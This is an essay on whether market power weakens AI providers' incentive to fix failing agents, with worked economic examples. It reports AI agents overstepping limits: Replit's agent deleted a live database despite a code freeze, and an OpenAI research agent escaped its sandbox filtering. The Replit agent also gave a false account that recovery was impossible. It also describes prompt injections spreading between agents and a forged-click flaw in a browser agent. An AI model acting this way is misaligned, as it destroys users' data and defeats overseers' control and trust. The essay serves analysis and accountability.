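# Market power and the incentive to fix failing AI agents

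## What it means to leave an AI agent's failure unfixed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a user, for example by reading mail, running code or making purchases. Agents fail by leaking data, deleting files or giving users false information. After each failure, the supplier must decide how much to spend on preventing a repeat, and it may spend nothing. Its decision may depend on whether its customers can easily go elsewhere. This is a question about market power, which economists studied in ordinary product markets long before AI agents existed.

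### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr. Lemkin was on the ninth day of a public experiment in "vibe coding", the practice of describing software in ordinary language and leaving the code to an AI. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr's published account. The agent ran a database command anyway and erased records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

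The harm was real but modest. The German technology site heise online reported in *Artificial intelligence* that the records were genuine, the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, describes the data loss as permanent, which Lemkin's account contradicts.

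The cause lay as much in Replit's design as in the model. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for previews, testing and live use, so an agent experimenting on the test version was working on the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund, and had his staff start separating the test and live databases that weekend. The first version of that separation came out the following Monday, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*. Replit announced in its release notes, *August 1, 2025*, that the agent could now consult Replit's own documentation, and that a redesigned screen made the test database easier to tell from the live one. Lemkin had blamed the agent's lack of access to that documentation for the false message about recovery. Replit also launched Plan Mode, in which a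 user can discuss changes with the agent without changing the code. In December 2025 Replit made a new database system the default for all new apps (Replit, 2025).

Replit seems to have known the remedy, separate development and production databases, before the failure. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, lists separate databases among the features in a Replit post on safer vibe coding, probably from May 2025. The fix also did not reach everyone quickly. Heise online reported in July 2025 that Replit expected the separation to cover all apps within weeks, but Replit's help page *Development and production databases*, revised after June 2026, still includes a test for owners whose older apps may run on one shared database. SaaStr also points out that a planning mode does not enforce a code freeze, which it calls an unsolved problem on every vibe-coding platform.

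Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was back within days. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, reports that he returned because he thought the other platforms would not be much better and he knew Replit best. By late 2025, SaaStr had more than ten apps running on Replit (SaaStr, 2025).

### The terms

A deployment failure is harm, or exposure to harm, that an AI product causes in use, either through its own error or through a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The Replit deletion was the product's own error, as was the case in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, where the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the firm Manifold Security on an exploitable flaw in Claude for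 Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a click was genuine, so any other browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and make the agent read the user's mail and documents. This counts as a failure even if no user lost anything.

A provider is a firm that supplies a model or agent and can fix it. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model or agent into its own service. One firm can be both. Replit was a deployer of one of Anthropic's Claude models and the provider of the agent Lemkin used, which ran on that model. Anthropic could have trained the model to respect a freeze more reliably, but only Replit could split the databases. Customers often cannot see this division. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*,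 argue that users may not know whether, or how, they depend on third-party providers. Such customers will find it hard to direct a complaint or a threat to leave at the firm that could act on it.

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing most of its customers, and leaving a flaw unfixed is one way to lower quality. One source of market power is the switching cost, which is what a customer must spend in money, time, data or retraining to change provider. Lemkin's switching cost was partly the skill he had built up. In a later post on SaaStr he described himself as "Replit Fluent", able to picture an app and know how to prompt the agent to build it, and he would have had to build up that knowledge again elsewhere. The agent's memory also added to his switching cost, because by late 2025 it retained the structure of his apps and the reasons for earlier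 design choices. Stocker and Lehr expect memory and personalisation to give providers new ways to hold on to customers.

Customers are locked in when switching costs keep them with a provider they would otherwise leave. Lemkin fits this definition only in part, since a customer who stays because the rivals are no better is not locked in, even if he is annoyed.

An externality here is harm to people who are neither the provider nor its customers, so the price does not reflect it. The executives in Lemkin's database had no contract with Replit. If the agent had published their records instead of deleting them, they would have suffered much of the harm and had no subscription to cancel.

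A provider underinvests when it spends less on a fix than the total harm the fix would prevent justifies. An unfixed flaw isn't proof of underinvestment, because removing some flaws would cost more than all the harm they will ever cause. A provider that leaves those flaws alone is spending the right amount.

### What a fix can be, and what it costs

The word "fix" covers measures of very different strength. A patch removes the flaw from the software, as when Replit gave each app two databases. Narrower permissions leave the model unchanged but limit what the agent can do. Replit's agent can now read a copy of the live data but cannot alter the original, and HackerNoon describes read-only modes in several other coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. A provider can also withdraw a feature altogether, as Replit did on 8 June 2026, when it shut down the old databases that copied apps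 had shared with their originals. The weakest measure is a warning. When a Replit customer publishes an update, the software flags database changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the customer has to judge whether the change is safe.

All of these require paying engineers, but the burden on customers may be greater. Replit's customers now pay for the computing and storage that the live database uses. Publishing an update can take their app offline briefly. Moving an older test database to the new system can take hours, and owners must then rewrite any code that contains the old database address. The shutdown of June 2026 cut some published apps off from their data until the owners repaired them.

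Fixing an agent can also make it less useful. An agent with read-only access can find a wrong entry in a live customer table but cannot correct it, so the owner has to switch on editing and do it by hand. The trade-off is greater in the browser case. Manifold rated the forged click as critical once the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", in which the agent reads mail without any visible prompt. Removing that mode would reduce the danger but bring back the approvals that the user had turned it on to avoid. A patch to ordinary software usually takes nothing from the customer, but an agent's risky capability is often the one people are paying for, so the cost of a fix has to include the profit lost from customers who will like the safer product less.

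### The decision rule

Suppose a provider learns of a flaw and can remove it at a known cost. Leaving the flaw in place will drive away some customers and may bring a penalty. The provider gains from fixing if

d × N × V + F > C

and society gains if

H > C.

| Term | Meaning | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| d | share of customers who would leave if the flaw stayed | 4% |
| N | number of customers | 1 million |
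| V | profit each customer brings | $600 |
| F | expected penalty | none |
| C | cost of the fix, including lost usefulness | $10 million |
| H | total harm the fix would prevent | $40 million |

Of the $40 million in harm, $25 million falls on customers and $15 million on other people. The example also assumes that every customer knows about the flaw, since customers who haven't heard of it can't leave because of it.

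If 4% would leave, the provider stands to lose 0.04 × 1,000,000 × $600, or $24 million. The fix costs $10 million, so the provider makes it even if it doesn't care about the harm itself, and society comes out $30 million ahead.

The break-even share is the value of d at which the two sides are equal:

d* = (C − F) / (N × V)

With no penalty, the break-even share is $10 million divided by $600 million, or 1.67%, about 16,700 customers out of a million. Below that share the provider saves money by leaving the flaw in place, although the harm is still four times the cost of removing it. A penalty lowers the break-even share. F is an expected value, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $40 million fine counts as $4 million and lowers the share to 1%.

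Because customer departures don't measure harm, the rule can lead to too few fixes or too many. At a departure rate of 4%, the provider will pay for any fix that costs less than $24 million, while society would benefit from any fix that costs less than $40 million. The provider therefore underinvests by skipping fixes that cost between those two amounts. It can also overinvest. If an alarming but nearly harmless flaw threatened $8 million of damage and still drove away 4% of customers, the provider would pay $10 million for a fix that prevents only $8 million of harm.

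V, the profit a customer would bring over the whole remaining relationship, is the hardest of these numbers to observe because firms rarely publish it. Replit's standard plans cost $25 and $35 a month at the time of the deletion, according to CPO Magazine, so $600 equals two years of the cheaper plan if serving the customer cost nothing. Heavy users pay far more. Lemkin ran up an extra $607 in roughly a week, but Replit has to pay for computing and models out of that revenue. The base figure of $600 is an illustration. If a provider had thinner margins, a larger share of customers would have to leave before a fix paid for itself.

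The rule also simplifies the choice by assuming that a provider either makes a fix or does not. Real providers choose among partial measures, as Replit did when it combined separate databases with a planning mode and clearer screens. One can still apply the same comparison to each measure in turn, weighing its cost against the departures, penalties and harm that it alone would prevent.

The rule plausibly explains why Replit responded quickly even though the customer did not leave. Athrappully reports that Lemkin's post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views. Many of those readers were presumably potential customers, and a growing provider has to count the customers it will fail to win as well as those it will lose. Replit also had several direct competitors, including Lovable, Bubble and Bolt, so its quick response is weak evidence of what a dominant provider would do. The public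 record does not include the cost of the repair or the number of customers who left.

Three views of how dominance affects this decision emphasize different terms of the rule. Some people expect lock-in to weaken the reason to fix, because they think d stays low after a failure when customers find it too hard to leave. Others expect size and reputation to strengthen it. They emphasize N and V, because a large provider has more profit at risk while the cost of writing a fix rises little with the number of customers. A third group thinks rivalry and harm to outsiders matter more than dominance. They emphasize H, because the provider's side of the rule leaves out the $15 million in harm to non-customers, whatever the provider's size.

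## The case that locked-in users weaken the reason to fix

Most of the argument that lock-in lowers d, the share of customers who would leave over a flaw, comes from economists' work on ordinary products. It combines a theory of how a monopolist chooses quality with a theory of switching costs.

### The customer at the margin

Michael Spence's "Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation" (1975) shows that a monopolist selling one version of a product at one price chooses its quality to suit the marginal customer, the one for whom the product is only just worth the price. Ellison's *Monopoly* (2022), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives a short version of the proof.

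Rank all possible customers from 0 to 1 by how much they value the product. A firm that sells to a share q of them sells to the top q, so its last customer stands at 1 − q. The firm can charge no more than the product is worth to that customer, which is v(s; 1 − q), where s is quality. Everyone ranked higher pays the same price. If each unit costs c(s) to supply, the firm's profit is

q × [v(s; 1 − q) − c(s)]

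The firm raises quality until the cost of a further improvement equals its value to the marginal customer, the one at 1 − q, because that value is how much the firm can add to the price. It ignores the improvement's value to customers ranked higher, since they would buy anyway. A planner maximizing total benefit would use the average value across all customers served. For a given number of customers, the firm therefore sets quality too low whenever the marginal customer values improvement less than the average customer does.

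In the base example, the fix costs $10 per customer and prevents an average of $25 in harm to each. Suppose half the customers use the agent lightly and would lose $5 each from the flaw, while the other half have connected it to their mail and accounts and would lose $45 each. If the light users are the marginal ones, the provider can raise its price by only $5 without losing them. It would collect an extra $5 million for a fix that costs $10 million, so it leaves the flaw in place, although the fix is worth $25 million to its customers in total.

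In Spence's model, which has no switching costs, customers above the margin stay because they like the product. Lock-in adds customers who stay because leaving is hard, and the firm has equally little reason to consider their preferences. Lock-in probably also affects who is on the margin. The users who can most easily leave an agent are those who have told it the least and connected it to the fewest services, and they have the least to lose from a leak. Someone with years of correspondence in the agent's memory has more to lose and would find it harder to leave.

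### Bargains first, rip-offs later

The theory of switching costs concerns sales to the same customers over time. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a seller gains power over a buyer once leaving would impose a switching cost on the buyer. Firms anticipate this and compete for new buyers with introductory offers and price wars.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, model two identical firms that compete for one customer over two periods and cannot commit to future prices. Suppose serving the customer costs $100 a year and switching firms costs him $60. In the second year, the firm he chose first can charge just under $160, because switching to a rival that charges its own cost of $100 would cost him $160 in total. Both firms anticipate this $60 profit, so they bid the first-year price down to $40. The customer pays $200 over the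 two years, which equals the cost of serving him.

In this model, the customer loses nothing overall and the seller has no reason to neglect flaws. A seller who could charge $160 for a safe product could charge only $130 for one that will do the customer $30 of harm, so it would gain from any fix that costs less than $30. Lock-in by itself predicts higher prices. To show that it also leads to unfixed flaws, the argument needs a reason why a provider would profit by cutting quality instead of raising its price.

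One plausible reason is that customers notice price rises more easily than cuts to security work. A provider has to tell every customer when it raises its subscription price, but it can cut its patching budget without telling anyone. Klemperer notes that long relationships usually run on short contracts, which leave both future prices and future quality open. He also compares lock-in to shops that advertise only some of their prices, and so tend to offer bargains on the advertised goods and rip-offs on the others. Farrell and Klemperer add in a footnote that an unadvertised extra that every customer ends up buying can represent the quality of the advertised product. The security of an AI agent fits that description well, because providers publish the price but not how much effort they spend on fixes.

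Larger firms have more reason to exploit locked-in customers. A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price has to balance exploiting the old ones against attracting new ones. Klemperer finds that the more customers a firm already has, the higher the price it will set, because exploiting them is more profitable than recruiting others. He calls this the "fat-cat" effect. If quality works as price does, a large provider will also spend less on fixes. But a large firm's high prices leave room for entrants who sell only to new customers, so large market shares tend to shrink.

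Economists have developed this theory much further than they have tested it. Klemperer writes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, though a few laboratory experiments suggest that they do. Amazon's search page is one of the better-documented cases of a dominant firm lowering quality. O'Reilly (2024) reports in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* that researchers found users keep clicking on the top results even when these are paid placements. The most-clicked advertised products were 17% more expensive than the best ordinary results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon replied that the research misrepresents limited data. The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect, because Amazon earns money on every worse result it sells, while a provider that ignores a flaw only saves the cost of repairing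 it.

### Why software ships with flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied this economics to security. He names three features of information markets: a product is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make but later copies cost almost nothing, and switching technologies is expensive for users. Together these features tend to produce a single winner, so releasing a product early is worth more than making it good. Anderson describes the resulting approach as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers it perfectly rational in many such markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

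Customers also choose an operating system partly for its applications, so its owner courts the developers who write them, and mandatory security makes those developers' work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security support, and why application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. The owner also shifts the cost of support to users.

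His evidence that incentives matter comes from cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's fraud complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, and banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. The comparison shows that a party able to prevent a loss takes less care when it doesn't bear that loss, whether or not it is dominant.

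The rush to market that Anderson describes happens before any company has won, so it would affect a crowded AI market as much as a concentrated one. Lock-in matters afterwards, when the winner decides whether to fix the product's flaws in later versions.

Two years later, Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists extended the case to a market that one firm already dominated. *CyberInsecurity* (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so nearly every computer had the same weaknesses, and worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread without having to guess much about their next target. Only a variety of software protects against this kind of cascade, because spare machines that run the same software have the same weaknesses. The report proposed that no operating system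 should exceed half of the installed base in government or in any critical industry.

They also blamed lock-in for the flaws themselves. Microsoft tied its applications to its operating system so tightly that rivals could not replace the parts, and the tying made the code larger and more complex. The authors did not count flaws, but inferred 15 to 35 times as many as in competing systems by assuming that complexity grows with the square of code size.

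Both sides of this dispute had a financial interest in it. The publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft during the 1990s antitrust case. CRN's *Security Guru* reported that the security firm @stake, which had Microsoft as a major client, fired Geer after the paper appeared.

Slammer is an awkward example for this argument, because Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw six months before the worm struck, and the damage came from customers who had not installed it. The monoculture argument therefore explains why H, the total harm, is large when one product is everywhere, but it doesn't show that the vendor was slow to fix the flaw. An AI provider that runs its agent on its own servers can update every customer at once, which removes the problem of uninstalled patches, but until it does, the same flaw exposes them all.

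### The argument applied to AI agents

Many people in security accepted concentration as a reasonable tradeoff because security is expensive, talent is scarce, and firms like Google and Apple could afford to invest in security and hire the talent. Sarah Myers West (2026), in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, calls this the "security monopoly" model and says that the leading AI laboratories now follow it with their in-house safety teams. Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, thinks the model never worked well enough because firms secured what they needed to sell their products, such as online payments, and left users exposed to the firms' own data collection. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 compromised web traffic worldwide, technology companies paid to maintain the open-source code at fault,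 but she says the money came during crises and was never enough.

Myers West expects agents to make this worse. The companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and need agents to earn the money back, so they have to ask users for more sensitive data and for permission to let agents act alone. Drawing on Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, she adds that any guardrail on an agent's autonomy or access to data takes away part of what makes it an agent. This is Anderson's point about developers in a new setting, and it raises C in the decision rule. Myers West gives no figures for what the companies spend on security, so her argument about incentives doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

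Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish platform agents, which a large company controls and runs in its own interest, from agent advocates, which answer only to the user. They expect platform agents to be harder to leave than any website, because an agent that has learned about its user over years gives far better service than a new one could. They cite ChatGPT's ability to refer to all of a user's past conversations and Gemini's use of search history. Platforms can make leaving even harder by designing their systems to work best with their own agents.

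The paper does not discuss how quickly anyone repairs flaws, and it grants that platform companies may have better safety and security practices than small rivals. It bears on fixes through d. One of its proposals is a rule that would stop platforms from blocking outside agents, and one claimed benefit is that users could credibly threaten to leave.

### The base example with 1% leaving

In the original example 4% of a million customers would leave over the flaw, and the provider stood to lose $24 million. Now suppose that three out of every four of those customers find that moving would cost them more than the flaw does. Only 1% leave, and the loss is

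0.01 × 1,000,000 × $600 = $6 million

The fix still costs $10 million, but leaving the flaw alone now costs the provider only $6 million, so it skips the fix and saves $4 million. It now turns down every fix that costs between $6 million and $40 million, the amount of harm at stake.

Even if only 1% of customers would leave, the fix pays for itself once V, the value of each customer, is above $1,000. Lock-in may raise V because it lets a provider charge more. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a firm's customer base should equal the total cost to those customers of switching away. Since lock-in lowers d but may also raise V, it weakens the reason to fix only if d falls by a larger proportion than V rises. The drop in d from 4% to 1% is an assumption, and whether it is realistic depends on how hard AI users find it to leave.

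### Spence's result can go either way

The marginal customer may care more about quality than the average one. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the light users on the margin are nervous and would pay $16 each for the fix, while the committed users would pay only $2. The provider can then raise its price by $16 and collect $16 million for a $10 million repair that is worth only $9 million to its customers. Ellison adds that a monopolist serves fewer people than a planner would, and that these are the people who value the product most, which often pushes quality back up. Ellison also notes that if all customers are alike, the monopolist chooses the right quality.

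Competition doesn't reliably do better than monopoly. Gaudin (2022), in *Quality and Imperfect Competition*, extends Spence's analysis to several competing firms and finds cases in which they supply too little quality where a monopolist would supply the right amount. This happens, for instance, when all customers value an improvement equally and a larger share of new sales comes from rivals after a price cut than after a quality improvement, which leads firms to focus on price.

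Under Spence's theorem, whether a dominant AI provider underinvests depends on how the customers who might leave differ from those who won't, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that such providers underinvest. With agents, there is fair reason to expect that difference to lead to underinvestment, since deep use makes it harder to leave and increases the damage a leak can do. The exception may be large companies, which have a great deal at stake but also have security staff and can bargain individually. A provider can sell them better protection at a higher price. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to keep passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. A provider that reserves its best safeguards for expensive plans would be doing something similar, and light users would go without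 them.

### New customers may be listening

A provider that is still growing also has to consider future customers. It usually runs one version of its agent for everyone, so it can't offer new customers a safe product while neglecting the old ones. In the 1% example, the provider would have to lose another $4 million in profit before the fix was worthwhile, which is the profit on about 6,700 customers. If it signs up 200,000 people a year, bad publicity that put off 3.3% of them would be enough. Microsoft's behavior offers some support for this. Geer and colleagues acknowledged that the company had recently begun to delay products for security reasons, and they took this as an admission that flaws threatened it more than late revenue did. They also read it as a sign of monopoly, since only a monopolist could afford to be late.

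Myers West accepts that the public and businesses want stronger guarantees before they adopt agents in earnest, but she does not think this demand is strong enough to change what AI companies do. Anderson's paper suggests why it might not be. He uses George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $2,000, the owners of good cars withdraw, and the price falls to $1,000 with only bad cars on sale. Someone choosing an AI agent is in much the same position, because a well-defended agent and a poorly defended one look alike until something goes wrong. Companies that buy agents have a further reason not to demand stronger guarantees. Anderson remarks that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because that choice is least likely to get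 them fired.

New customers therefore push a provider to fix failures only when they hear of a failure and can tell that a rival is safer. They heard about the Replit deletion, but Lemkin's return suggests that they couldn't tell whether a rival was safer. Telang and Wattal's study of software vendors' share prices gives one measure of how much such news costs a vendor. The pressure from new customers also weakens as a market fills up and fewer people sign up. If the same provider signed up only 20,000 people a year, the flaw would have to put off a third of them for the fix to pay for itself.

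## The case that size and reputation strengthen the reason to fix

Lock-in lowers the share of customers who would leave over a flaw. But a dominant provider also tends to earn more from each customer, so it loses more when one leaves. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how the prospect of losing that profit can lead a seller to maintain quality. Size may also strengthen the reason to fix a flaw because the cost of repairs may hardly rise with the number of customers.

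### Profit as a bond

Nobody can write a contract that covers every flaw an AI agent might have. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat sales is enough to make a seller deliver good quality anyway. They concluded that the price must exceed costs by enough to make the profit on future sales, discounted to the present, larger than the gain from cheating. A seller whose price barely covers its costs has little future profit to lose. The margin works like a bond that the seller forfeits if buyers catch it cheating.

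Carl Shapiro's "Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations" (1983) calculates how large the margin has to be. Suppose a provider spends $100 a year to serve a customer with careful security work and $80 without it, and the interest rate is 10%. If it skimps, it saves $20 in the first year, and then the customer notices and leaves. If it does the work, it earns its margin every year from then on, and a yearly margin of m dollars is worth m / 0.10 today. Careful work pays if

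m / 0.10 ≥ $20, so m ≥ $2

The provider therefore has to charge at least $102. At $101 it would earn more by cutting the security work and letting its reputation decline. Shapiro adds that a legal minimum standard reduces the margin needed, because it limits how much a firm can save by skimping. If the law required at least $90 of spending on each customer, a margin of $1 would be enough. But the minimum also removes cheaper products that some buyers would have preferred.

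The $2 margin is small because the example assumes that every customer notices within a year and leaves. The margin grows quickly when either assumption fails. In the last two rows below, the customers who stay keep paying the same price for worse service.

| When customers notice | Share who then leave | Yearly margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | All | $2.00 |
| After 3 years | All | $6.62 |
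| After 5 years | All | $12.21 |
| After 1 year | Half | $24.00 |
| After 1 year | A quarter | $68.00 |

Lock-in weakens the bond far more than slow detection does, but it also raises the margin. In Farrell and Klemperer's example, a switching cost of $60 let the seller charge almost $60 above cost. A margin of that size keeps the provider careful only if at least 27.5% of customers would leave after learning that its security is poor.

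The theory offers a partial answer to Anderson's used-car problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Subscribers deal with the same provider every month, and even those who can't judge its security can see whether it has much to lose. Klein and Leffler treat advertising as a good sign because a firm can't recover the money it spent on its name if the name becomes worthless. Assets that a firm could sell don't give the same assurance. An AI company's data centres reassure buyers less than its brand does, because the company could lease them to someone else after a scandal.

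This argument doesn't require a dominant seller. Several trusted brands can each charge a premium and have a reason to protect it. Market power is one source of high margins, but it often means customers have nowhere better to go, and the premium works as a bond only if customers can leave.

### One repair for ten million customers

A provider that hosts its own agent has to write a patch only once, however many customers it has. In the lock-in example, the provider skipped a $10 million fix because it stood to lose only $6 million. With ten million customers and the same 1% leaving, the loss is

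0.01 × 10,000,000 × $600 = $60 million

The larger provider makes the fix and comes out $50 million ahead. To justify the cost, either provider must expect to lose about 16,700 customers without the fix, which is one in 60 for the smaller firm and one in 600 for the larger.

The harm also grows with the customer base. If the harm per customer is unchanged, the total is now $400 million, and the provider still skips any fix that costs between $60 million and $400 million. Relative to the harm, its incentive is no stronger than the small firm's, since both stand to lose 15 cents for every dollar of harm. Size helps because the cost of the fix stays the same while the harm and the provider's potential loss grow.

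Some of the cost may grow with the number of users, because a fix that makes an agent less useful reduces the profit from each of them. Suppose the $10 million consists of $4 million in engineering and $6 million in lost profit. A provider with ten times the customers still spends $4 million on engineering but loses $60 million in profit. The fix costs this larger provider $64 million, more than the $60 million at stake, so it also skips the fix.

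Safeguards that run on every request also cost more as use grows. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) estimate that training GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million and that answering ChatGPT's more than 900 million users costs perhaps $5 billion. A filter that added 1% to the cost of answering users would cost $50 million. The scale argument is strong for a patch like Replit's split databases and weaker for constant monitoring or new limits on what an agent may do. Comparing how quickly browser makers of different sizes release patches is a better test of the argument than this arithmetic.

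A large provider also captures more of the benefit when a fix protects people connected to its users. One example is a fix that stops a prompt injection from spreading between AI agents. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. The Chinese business daily 北京商报 (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that in September 2026 OpenAI published simulations in which an agent that followed such instructions copied them into its output, and other agents read them and passed them on. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations.

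Suppose a flaw lets instructions of this kind spread at random among agents. If a provider serves 10% of all agent users, about $10 of every $100 of onward harm falls on its own customers, and the rest is an externality. At 80%, about $80 falls on its own customers. This gives the provider more reason to fix the flaw only if those customers can trace the harm to it and leave. Harm to people who use no agent, presumably including most of the executives in Lemkin's database, remains an externality however large the provider grows. Dominance also makes such an attack easier, as Geer and colleagues argued about Windows, because one set of instructions works on nearly everyone.

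### Market power and innovation

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, defend some market power in AI on different grounds. They argue that the industry doesn't tend towards monopoly, because a rival can train a model almost as good as the leader's about six months later for a fraction of the price. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model, which far outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million. If a few firms gained market power anyway, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now. They read the work of the 2025 Nobel economics laureates Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to keep them moving but can still profit from an invention. An industry with about four firms at the frontier and others close behind may already be near that point.

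Goldstein and Salib's argument is about innovation, and they do not claim that profitable providers run safer products. They sympathise with the fear that advanced AI threatens humanity but set it aside as "orthogonal to the question of market power". They want governments to regulate dangers such as cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, but think antimonopoly law is the wrong tool.

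Their essay does address product quality in one place, where they credit competition from cheap followers with stopping the leaders from letting their products decay. Followers also shorten the time during which a leader earns high profits, which makes the bond smaller. In one of their scenarios for 2045, each of four leading companies takes in $10 trillion a year and keeps about 1% of it as profit. At that margin, a customer who pays $600 in total is worth only $6 to the provider. If 1% of ten million customers left, the provider would lose $600,000, and it would need about 167 million customers for the $10 million fix to pay for itself. Companies of the size they imagine might well have that many, so scale could make up for the thin margin.

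### Costly corrections in 2026

The two leading American AI companies both gave up time and money for safety in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research agent had found a gap in the filtering of its sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet, and reached a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI then closed the gap at two layers and abandoned that training run.

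It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). After that attack, OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems, which led to significant costs and delays for its most advanced research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

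Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also delayed the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks.

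Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The gain in safety may be much smaller than the commercial cost. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues.

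These are large sacrifices, but they are only indirect evidence about how providers treat failures in products already on sale. The escape at OpenAI happened in a research system, and ChatGPT kept running during the pause. Anthropic's hold applies to models that customers don't yet have. Both companies showed that they will give up some future profit, but not that they will repair an agent that locked-in customers are already paying for.

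### Reputation or fear of legislation

Customers were probably not the main audience. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A provider that is turning people away loses little when a subscriber leaves, because it can replace them.

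Employees fit the theory better than customers do. Researchers can see a company's security from the inside and can find work at a rival within weeks, so they meet both of the theory's conditions, which customers often don't. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over. Those companies, he says, then take much more interest in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Siddiqui reports that resignations and public warnings from former researchers preceded OpenAI's more cautious turn. Investors mattered too, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Share-price studies give some idea of how much a failure costs a company among investors.

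The companies also had much to fear from government. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release, and a week later the government restricted Anthropic's newly released Fable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the administration was still working out how to review models before release when OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down. All of this raises F, the expected penalty in the decision rule.

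But Condon reports that in the week OpenAI disclosed its September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei asks for more regulation, including mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company acting only from fear of legislation would have little reason to ask for this, although it might want its rivals bound by rules it already follows.

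The two motives are hard to separate from outside, and they probably worked together. OpenAI paused after embarrassing incidents at a time of political pressure, so either motive could explain it. Anthropic's training delay is better evidence that reputation or conviction played a part, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Mowshowitz (2026) is more guarded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

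Outsiders also have trouble checking what a pause achieves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Companies can change their promises, too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models when another company has already released such models. Altman responded to the same competitive pressure by discussing a joint pause with rival laboratories, which Siddiqui thought would be difficult to agree on.

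## The case that rivalry and harm to outsiders matter more than dominance

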